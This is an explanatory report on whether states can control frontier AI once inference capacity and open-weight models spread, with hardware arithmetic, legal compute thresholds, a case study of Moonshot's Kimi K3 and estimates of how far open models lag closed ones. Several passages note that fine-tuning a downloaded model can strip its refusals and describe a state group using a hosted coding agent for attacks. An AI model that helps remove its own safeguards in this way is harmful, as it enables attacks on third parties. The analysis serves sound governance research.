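# The spread of capacity to run AI and the feasibility of international control of frontier AI

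## What it takes to run an AI model, and where states can intervene

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models at a given time. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that building one takes tens to hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Only a few companies in the United States and China can do this. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, and developers have released some of the strongest models for anyone to download. International control of frontier AI would mean that states, alone or by agreement, decide who builds and uses these models. How feasible that is depends a good deal on which of the two activities, building or running, a government can see and stop.

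### Training, weights and inference

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, a computer performs multiplications and additions using billions of stored numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. In training, the developer sets these numbers by feeding the model trillions of tokens of text and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model to get outputs. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can do this without the training data or the developer's involvement.

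By the usual approximations, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token and inference takes two. Training requires far more computation in total mainly because a training run covers trillions of tokens and an answer perhaps a few thousand. The model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, is well behind today's best, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) contains nearly all the numbers needed for an example. Training took 2.1 million hours on H100s, the Nvidia data-centre chips that serve as a common yardstick for computing power (hence "H100-equivalents"). A single H100 can run the trained model, but would have needed about 240 years to train it.

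OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, making it an open-weight model that anyone may download, run and modify. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and customers send their requests to its servers or a partner's. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls this gives the host: monitoring usage, limiting the rate of requests, cutting off abusive customers, updating the safeguards and withdrawing the model. None of these controls applies to a downloaded copy. Its holder can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) until it stops refusing dangerous requests, shrink it to run on cheaper machines and pass it on, all without the developer knowing.

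OpenAI acknowledged this in the model card for gpt-oss-120b. Before release, it fine-tuned the model the way an attacker might and concluded that the result still fell below its "High" danger level in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. That conclusion comes from a single assessment of one model. Licence terms add little protection once weights are public. As proof, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites Meta's open models, which users allegedly put to military use even though the licence forbade it.

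The benefits of publishing a model include private use on local machines, adaptation to languages that the big providers neglect, and independent auditing. Publication also means that a capability first available only through one company's servers tends to become public. The delay, known as the lag, is currently a matter of months.

### How much hardware inference takes

Three short formulas cover most of what follows. The first concerns memory, because a machine that cannot hold the weights cannot run the model at any useful speed:

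memory for weights (bytes) = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8, or M = N × q ÷ 8

Engineers can choose to store each weight in fewer bits, which is called quantization and usually makes the model less accurate. With 116.8 billion parameters at 16 bits each, gpt-oss-120b would fill about 234 gigabytes and need at least three of the 80-gigabyte chips that were standard when it came out. OpenAI instead stored most of the weights at 4.25 bits. At that size for every weight, the formula gives 62 gigabytes; the actual file is about 65 because some two billion parameters stay at higher precision. The model therefore fits on one chip with roughly 15 gigabytes to spare. Some of that space holds the model's working record of the conversations in progress, which grows with their number and length.

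Speed is less intuitive. For each new token the processor has to fetch weights from memory, and with a single user the fetching takes longer than the arithmetic. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) works this through for an ordinary desktop or server processor, which can do about a trillion operations a second but fetch only about 50 gigabytes. To stay busy it would need 20 operations for every byte. A 4-bit weight occupies half a byte and takes part in two operations, so the processor gets four per byte and spends most of its time waiting. Hence the second formula:

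ceiling on tokens per second for one user = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token, or S = B ÷ R

AI chips owe much of their advantage to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor. Bandwidth is the rate at which data moves out of memory. According to *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), an H100 can read its full 80 gigabytes of memory in about 24 milliseconds, a rate of about 3,300 gigabytes a second. If it had to read all 65 gigabytes of gpt-oss-120b for every token, it could not exceed about 50 tokens a second.

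The model does not have to read all its weights for each token, because it has a mixture-of-experts design. Most of each layer's weights are divided into 128 blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks four of them for each token. Only 5.1 billion of the 116.8 billion parameters are active at any one step, so the processor reads about 5 gigabytes per token, which raises the ceiling to about 670 tokens a second. The idle experts must stay in memory because they may be used for the next token. The total parameter count therefore determines how much memory a user needs, while the active count determines how fast the model can run. Even the desktop processor, with enough memory to hold the file, would have a ceiling of about ten tokens a second, which is slow but enough for a job that can run overnight.

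These are ceilings, and expensive chips can fall well short of them. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured chips running models of seven to eight billion parameters for one user at a time. The modest L4 reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, while the H100 reached only 27%. The bottleneck on the H100 was the delay in issuing instructions to it. Adding chips helps only up to a point. In Erdil's calculations, the time chips spend communicating eventually outweighs the time they save by sharing the reading.

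A company with many customers can reduce the waiting per user, because a chip that has fetched a weight can use it for several users' tokens before fetching the next. On the desktop processor described above, five users could share each read before arithmetic became the limit; on data-centre chips the number is much larger. Mixture-of-experts models complicate this slightly, because different users' tokens go to different experts. If the routing is random, Erdil's formula implies that a batch of 100 requests to gpt-oss-120b uses about 96% of the expert weights. The chip then reads nearly the whole model at every step, but that is still only about 0.6 gigabytes per user, compared with 5 for a user served alone. Large hosts can therefore serve each user far more cheaply than a hobbyist can.

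The last formula gives scale:

number of copies = total capacity ÷ capacity each copy needs, or K = C ÷ c

An actor's inference capacity is how much AI work it can run at one time. About 970 H100s could have trained gpt-oss-120b in ninety days, and the same chips could then hold 970 copies of the model, each serving many conversations at once. Inference capacity is limited by memory, bandwidth or arithmetic, whichever runs out first, so counting chips by arithmetic alone is a poor way to measure it. Epoch AI also considers memory and the links between chips when it compares hardware for inference, and finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

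The first and last formulas matter most for politics. It takes roughly $34,000, the price of an H100 at its release in 2022, to start running a model of this size. A small firm or a criminal group can afford that, but only a large company or a state can run a hundred thousand copies.

### What the law counts

Lawmakers have mostly identified the most powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act is the main example in force. The European Commission's guidelines use a threshold of 10^23 FLOP to help define a general-purpose model. Under *Article 51* of the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities or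 impact. In either case, the provider must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, regardless of how much inference anyone runs.

In the United States, Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) set a higher threshold. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, and to describe how they protected the weights. Owners of very large computing clusters, defined as those with a theoretical capacity "for training AI" of at least 10^20 operations a second (about 100,000 H100s), also had to report. A data centre used only for inference might have met that definition, but its owner would have had to report only its existence, location and total computing power, not the models running there. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

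Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the European and American rules with Britain's emerging code of practice and found that none of them places obligations on inference. Ansari still regards training thresholds as a useful first screen, with good reason, since big training runs are few and their developers are easy to identify. But thresholds miss capability that is added later or gained in other ways. A developer can let a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might take only 10^24 with enough extra inference. A model can also learn from the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and a provider in the EU does not have to count the computation that went into the stronger model. Small training runs can also produce useful open models. Training gpt-oss-120b took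 2.1 million chip-hours on H100s. Even at the H100's full rated speed, about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as models grow. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. When a 10^25 FLOP cutoff came up again in the American debate in late November 2026, former White House adviser David Sacks objected that it would burden smaller developers. EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) that leading models are now at roughly 10^27.

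The United States has meanwhile tried a different trigger in Executive Order 14409 (June 2026), which directs agencies to identify "covered frontier models" by their ability in cyber operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the review that follows as voluntary, with the government getting 30 days with a new system before the company releases it to other trusted partners. Cyber ability is a closer measure of the actual danger than FLOP, but this review is also a check before release, and a developer can decline it.

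### Four places to intervene

A state that wants to influence who uses advanced AI can act on the chips, the weights, access to hosted models, or use itself.

Chips are the most tangible of these. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all the leading-edge AI chips, three companies make most of the HBM, and one Dutch firm makes the lithography machines that the whole chain relies on. Since October 2022, the United States has used this concentration to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China through export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before sending goods, software or technology to foreigners. Inspectors can also find and count chips, which helps with verification, or checking that parties to an agreement are keeping it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that governance should move to the hardware because weights are files that anyone can copy instantly,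 and so "resemble encryption more than centrifuges". But chips can be smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of the country's computing power. Chip controls affect how many copies of a model a rival can run, but do very little about a small group that needs only one card.

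Governments have to control weights before they are published. A government can demand tests, require security against theft, or forbid release. For the riskiest models, *Beyond the Binary* suggests letting only credentialed researchers download the weights. These measures bind only developers within the government's reach. If a developer elsewhere publishes an equivalent model, the restrictions will only have delayed the spread of that capability.

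Day-to-day control works best when a company hosts the model, because every request passes through that company and a government can instruct it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it attributed to the Chinese state, using its coding agent against some thirty organisations; the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Had the group run an open-weight model on its own machines, no host could have noticed. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes this case alongside the American order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. It calls the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries "dependent states", though they are dependent to varying degrees. Companies that rent out chips could also control access by checking who their customers are. Ansari thinks much of the technology for supervising inference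 already exists at commercial providers, but rates none of it adequate against a capable state that runs its own servers.

Finally, states can intervene when a model is used. They can punish a harmful act whatever model the offender ran, and the 2026 executive order directs prosecutors to prioritize cybercrime committed with AI. States can also make such acts harder by securing likely targets. These measures still work after a model's weights are published, while the others mostly do not. Prosecution is limited, however, when the offender is in a country that will not cooperate, or when the damage is too great for later punishment to matter much.

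### Spread and rivalry

One of the two worries driving the demand for control is diffusion, the spread of AI capability to more actors, which is called proliferation when the capability is dangerous. Woodward and Rogoyski report a British government finding that an early-2026 model could attempt a realistic simulated attack on a company network for about £65, though no public model at the time could complete the attack. They argue that fairly unskilled people are becoming able to do work that once took a team of experienced operators. They add that the campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords, so the danger depends heavily on how well the targets secure their systems.

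The other worry is a race between a few states. According to figures cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. A government that fears its rival will soon have better models, or run far more copies of them, has a reason to hurry and to reject limits if it cannot verify that its rival is complying. In such a race, total computing capacity matters more than access to any one downloadable model.

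Measures against one of these dangers can worsen the other. Keeping weights closed denies them to criminals, but it also leaves dependent states at the mercy of the producers. Woodward and Rogoyski advise such states to run open-weight models on hardware they control, since almost none of them can train their own frontier models. If one producer restricts its models, another can win those customers by publishing its own, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that demand would then move to less transparent suppliers.

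## Kimi K3: a near-frontier model that anyone can download

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Its scores came close to those of the best American models then on sale. Anyone can download and keep a copy, but few people own a machine that can run it.

### The model, its scores and its licence

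K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. For each token it uses 16 of its 896 experts, so 104 billion parameters are active at a time, according to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. In the launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the company conceded that the model still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The model card compares K3 with these two and with an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the results, in per cent:

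| Benchmark | What it tests | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | expert questions in many fields | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
| CritPt | research-level physics | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | jobs at a computer's command line | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 84.6 |
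| DeepSWE | software engineering | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| BrowseComp | finding obscure facts on the web | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | operating a desktop computer | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | 55.7 |

Some of K3's wins over Fable 5 are partly due to Anthropic's safeguards, which redirect certain requests to a weaker model. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, K3 scored 42 and Fable 5 scored 35, but Fable 5 fell back to the weaker model on 35% of tasks.

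Outside testers also placed K3 near the top. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that it came third on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and first among open models. It did worse at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' testing institutes, K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* also lists mathematics as a weak point. K3 can therefore fairly be called "near-frontier" in coding and office work, though the label is generous in other areas.

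Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts this with R1, the Chinese open model released in January 2025, and concludes that Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount substitute. Still, on 1 September the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model and scored three points lower on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

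The number of sellers matters more for control than the price, because a customer cut off by one host can go to another. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) counted seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, on the day the weights came out. Most charged the same price as Moonshot.

The licence gives Moonshot some control over those hosts. A company that sells access to models, and whose group has revenue of more than $20 million over twelve months, must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The licence for the previous generation, K2, only required large users to display the model's name. The new clause protects Moonshot's hosting income but does not address misuse, and someone who runs K3 in secret has little reason to comply with it.

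Moonshot announced a successor, K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and released the weights in early November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes it as the same base model with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. It scored 92.7% at reconstructing three-dimensional objects as design files, while both closed models scored about 96%. Maier points out that Moonshot ran its own model at maximum effort and took its rivals' scores from leaderboards, company pages and its own runs, so a difference of a point or two means little.

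### What it takes to run K3

Moonshot trained K3 to work with weights of about 4 bits each. The memory formula then gives

M = N × q ÷ 8 = 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

A common type of AI server holds eight accelerators (AI chips). If each has 192 gigabytes of memory, as Nvidia's B200 does, the server has 1,536 gigabytes. In theory, K3 just fits, leaving 136 gigabytes for the conversations in progress.

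In practice K3 does not fit. Its number format attaches a shared scaling factor to each small block of weights, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1,490 gigabytes. Some parameters presumably stay at higher precision, as they do in gpt-oss-120b. Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, downloaded the files and found that they came to 1,561 gigabytes, 25 more than the server can hold.

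The official instructions for vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, therefore start at eight of Nvidia's newer B300s, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each, or sixteen B200s. AMD (2026) ran K3 on eight of its MI355X chips, also with 288 gigabytes each. A pre-release recipe, vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), lists two servers of Nvidia's older H200s as verified. Hyperstack ran the model on 32 of the even older H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, spread over four servers. The model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started, with the full million-token window available.

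Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 accelerators for efficiency. A host of that size can serve many users each time it reads the model's weights, so it can sell access to K3 for less than a lone user would pay to run it.

Renting Hyperstack's 32 H100s costs $64 an hour, or about $46,000 a month and $560,000 a year. Buying them at the H100's 2022 launch price of roughly $34,000 each would cost about $1.1 million, not including servers, networking and electricity. One server with eight newer chips should be cheaper. Eight chips at the old H100 price would cost $272,000, but the newer ones each have 3.6 times the memory and presumably sell for more, so the server would probably cost several hundred thousand dollars.

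At these prices, almost any organisation can rent enough hardware to run K3. A small firm, a university group or a criminal gang can afford $1,500 for a day's use. Medium-sized companies, well-funded criminal groups and nearly all governments could buy the hardware outright.

The price keeps most individuals from running K3 at a useful speed. K3 reads about 55 gigabytes of weights per token. A server with enough ordinary memory to hold the files, reading perhaps 320 gigabytes a second, could generate at most six tokens a second. A patient person could still ask it questions, but an agent would need about two days to generate a million tokens.

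K3 is so large that small actors who cannot buy the hardware to run it have to rent chips or use a company that hosts the model. A government can order chip rental companies and hosts to check their customers, but only those within its jurisdiction, and K3's hosts may be in different countries.

K3's size also makes large stocks of chips more valuable. A hundred thousand H100s could hold a hundred thousand copies of gpt-oss-120b, but only about 3,100 copies of K3, at 32 chips each. Every government can download K3, but those with few chips can run very few copies.

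### How far behind open models are

K3 and K3.1 Pro are only two releases, and a government planning around the lag needs to know how long it usually is. Epoch AI has measured it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For its October 2025 estimate, it measured how long open models took to statistically match each score that a leading closed model had reached. Between January 2023 and October 2025, the average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and the average difference in score was 7 points. The lag varied widely. Open models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, which DeepSeek-V2 did first, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was for a time level with the best closed model.

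Epoch AI used a different method in May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

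The 5% rule is lenient, since a model can pass it while probably still being worse. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence of a growing gap, because the method changed and the earlier figure had a wide interval around it.

A separate analysis in 2026 examined 17 benchmarks individually. It set thresholds on each, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time from when a closed model first crossed a threshold to when an open model did. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, crossed several in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later. The lag was 4–6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8–10 months on those whose questions the organisers keep private. Both lags were smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

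Mozilla measured the lag in the length of tasks that models can complete, using data from the evaluator METR. METR records how long a task takes a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla put open models 4.4 months behind. The task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so the ratio between the two is

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74.

The best open model can manage a task of about seven hours when the best closed model can manage one of twelve. Mozilla also found that the open models' task length was doubling faster than the closed models', every 3.9 months, which would close the gap if the trend lasted.

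*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, counting the days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. A government that expects a three-month lag is therefore relying on what a very few developers choose to publish, and Beijing's policy on releases could lengthen the lag.

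### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference between results on public and private benchmarks probably comes from tuning. A developer can train a model on problems that resemble a public test, or fail to remove the test's questions from the training data, and either one raises the score more than the underlying ability. Epoch AI thinks open developers do more of this than closed ones, and says this is one reason its own estimate may be too low. Even private tests tend to contain well-defined problems with answers that a program can check, so the gap may be even larger in messier everyday work.

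Some of the gap on private tests may come from how the models are hosted. To keep their questions secret, organisers often send them to outside hosts that promise not to store them, rather than to the Chinese developer. If the host has set up the model slightly wrong, the score drops and the open model looks further behind than it is. K3 is easy to misconfigure. Moonshot warns that its output can become "highly unstable" if the software around it does not pass back all of its earlier reasoning. Closed developers have also had some exposure to the material in a few of the supposedly private tests, which makes their lead look longer than it is. The estimate of eight to ten months is therefore probably somewhat too high, and the estimate of four months is probably too low.

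The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the choice of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, object to using one fixed set of benchmarks for models of all periods, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Once open and closed models both score near the maximum on an old test, it can no longer show a gap between them. The gap also varies by subject. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in hacking than on the general index.

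None of these methods can count a model that nobody outside the company has tested. Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after the release, the measured lag is four months, but the capability has existed for seven. The extra three months help defenders only if the company lets them use the model or warns them what it can do.

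A lag in months is also a poor guide to whether an open model is good enough for a particular purpose. Cloutier and colleagues observe that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, despite the attention it received, whereas K3 and another Chinese open model, GLM-5.3, can do many of the coding jobs on which Anthropic built its business. Similarly, if a harmful task needs only the ability that closed models had in the spring, an open model that trails by eight months will be able to do it by the end of the year.

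### Distillation and the small lag

American officials say Chinese developers keep so close to the frontier through distillation, which means training a model on answers collected in bulk from a stronger one. This can replace a good deal of costly trial and error. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

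On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026). In the same report, an unnamed American official said Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

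Figures on computing power fit either account. Moonshot's K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index after an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. GPT-5, released almost six months earlier, scored 150, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate for its training is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. By these estimates, Moonshot came within two points using about an eleventh of the computation. Learning from American models' answers could explain part of the difference, but so could better methods, and Moonshot has clearly found some. It credits K3's new architecture and training recipes with making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2.

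American companies could lengthen the lag considerably by detecting and blocking the accounts that collect answers if distillation is the main cause, but less if it is one cause of several. Holding a model back delays distillation as well as use, because a rival cannot collect answers from a model it cannot access. The public evidence does not settle how much either measure would lengthen the lag, and the strongest claim comes from an official on one side of the dispute.

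### The hacking data Moonshot removed

Moonshot has tried to make an open release less dangerous by limiting its model's hacking ability. While training K3.1 Pro, it noticed that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Maier, the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. Moonshot announced the change about a week after Beijing proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported.

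To measure the effect of the removal, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without it. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the target run code of the attacker's choosing. Within three attempts, the unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released one on 81.0%. K3 had succeeded on only 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

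The removal therefore undid about a sixth of the increase since K3. It also increases the number of attempts an attacker needs. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the released model would succeed on about 43% of attempts and the unfiltered one on about 54%. An attacker would then need five attempts with the released model to do at least as well as with three on the unfiltered one. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and a model may fail at some however many times it tries, but on this evidence the filter is a modest obstacle.

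Filtering is still harder to undo than training a model to refuse. Fine-tuning can remove refusals quite easily, whereas restoring missing skills requires finding suitable material and training on it, though much of that material is public. Filtering also hurts defenders, because the skills that help an attacker exploit a flaw also help a security team test its own software. Moonshot itself argues that open models are valuable for checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

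Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It justified releasing K3.1 Pro by saying that the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This standard depends on what competitors have released, so it sets no fixed limit on how dangerous an open model may be. As closed models get better at hacking, Moonshot can publish more capable weights and still meet it.

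## Models that run on a single gaming graphics card

Kimi K3 is too large for most individuals to run at a useful speed, but much smaller open models run on a single graphics card made for video games. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to fit on one such card typically matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost under $2,500. The same money would pay for 39 hours on Hyperstack's 32-chip setup for K3.

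Someone who owns such a card can run the model without a hosting company or a chip rental firm, so a government cannot use those companies to identify who is running the model or to stop that person from running it.

### How far behind the small models are

Epoch AI first estimated the largest model each generation of card could hold, with the weights stored at about 4 bits each. The limit was 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090, which has 24 gigabytes of memory, and 40 billion for the 5090, which has 32. Epoch AI then fitted one straight line to the top scores of open models within those limits and another to the top scores of all models, and measured the average distance between the two lines.

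| Measure | What it tests | Average lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a combination of several benchmarks | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | general knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 7.4 |
| LM Arena | which of two answers people prefer | 12.4 |

The index includes both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, so the three shorter lags are not independent. In a typical case, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. The best closed model had reached 87% by July 2025.

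Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. For example, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, released in August 2025, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as Anthropic's best model of October 2024, a lag of nine months. On MMLU-Pro it scored 52%, close to Anthropic's best model of November 2023, a lag of twenty months. Tuning could explain the difference, but so could the limited number of facts that four billion parameters can hold.

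*How far behind are open models?* found that the lag was nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones. If the same is true of small models, a measured lag of seven months is really more than a year. The longer lag on LM Arena also suggests that the benchmarks overstate small models' abilities, although small models were catching up there, gaining 125 points a year against 80 for frontier models.

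Results from 2026 show a similar lag. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* describes an April comparison in which Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, with 27 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion, scored about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. Artificial Analysis (2026) adds in its account of the comparison that small models could match frontier reasoning models from less than a year earlier with their own reasoning mode turned off, and therefore with far less computation.

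By August, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 had scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index. Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that this matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and was one point below GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model 28 times as large. Willison has since run Qwen 3.8 on a laptop.

In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would fit on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, and called the estimate conservative. Judging by the index, this had nearly happened by August 2026. Qwen 3.8 may still be unable to replace GLM-5.2 in long, messy jobs. Pateder, in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, assumes that small models take another 6 to 12 months to match larger ones in real work after matching them on benchmarks.

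### What fits on the card

A model with 32 billion parameters shows what the hardware allows. Stored at 4 bits per weight, it takes up

M = N × q ÷ 8 = 32 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 16 gigabytes,

which is half the memory of an RTX 5090. At 16 bits per weight it would take up 64 gigabytes and need at least two of the cards. The 5090 can read about 1,800 gigabytes a second from its memory. If the model uses all its weights for every token, the ceiling for one user is

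S = B ÷ R = 1,800 ÷ 16 ≈ 110 tokens a second.

Real speeds are lower, but even at half the maximum speed, the card could produce a million tokens in about five hours. K3 would take about two days to produce as many on a server with ordinary memory.

The other half of the memory fills up quickly. Epoch AI assumes slightly more than 4 bits per weight in practice, which brings the weights to about 17 gigabytes. It allows another 2 gigabytes for software and 7 for the model's working record of an 8,000-token conversation, for a total of about 26, which fits on the card. But reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which increases the record to about 16 gigabytes and the total to about 35, more than the card holds. Users can compress the record or move part of the model into the computer's ordinary memory, with some loss of quality or speed. A gaming card is therefore better suited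 to short questions than to an agent that has to work with a large body of code at once.

Mixture-of-experts models ease the limit on speed but not the limit on memory. Alibaba's Qwen4 35B A3B, which shares the lead in Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, a ranking of open models with 4 to 40 billion parameters, has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 17.5 gigabytes of memory but reads only 1.5 gigabytes per token, so it can generate at most about 1,200 tokens a second.

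### Why small models keep improving

A 32-billion-parameter model fits on the card only if it is quantized, meaning that its weights are stored in fewer bits. This saving is largely a one-off, because going much below 4 bits tends to make the answers noticeably worse.

Distillation has done more to improve models of a fixed size. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a version trained on the answers of its much larger R1. This version scored 62%, and its weights took up no more memory than the original's. Better training methods and data also help. LG's EXAONE 4.0, which has about as many parameters, scored 74% in July 2025.

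Hardware contributes too. The RTX 5090 has only 8 gigabytes more memory than the 4090, but it raised Epoch AI's size limit from 28 to 40 billion parameters. The performance per dollar of AI chips in general has grown 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

Small models may not keep up with larger ones indefinitely. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) suggests that below some number of parameters a model is probably too small to be a strong general agent, however well its developer distils it. It also describes heavily distilled models as more brittle. Nobody has established that minimum size, but if dangerous tasks need a model of several hundred billion parameters, anyone attempting them will have to buy or rent data-centre chips.

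### The falling price of a given ability

People who rent a model instead of owning a card have also seen costs fall. Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match each of a series of earlier scores on six benchmarks. Up to early 2025, the price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the task and the score, with a median of 50-fold. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 beat GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond at $0.12 per million tokens. Phi 4 has only about 15 billion parameters, so it also fits on a gaming card.

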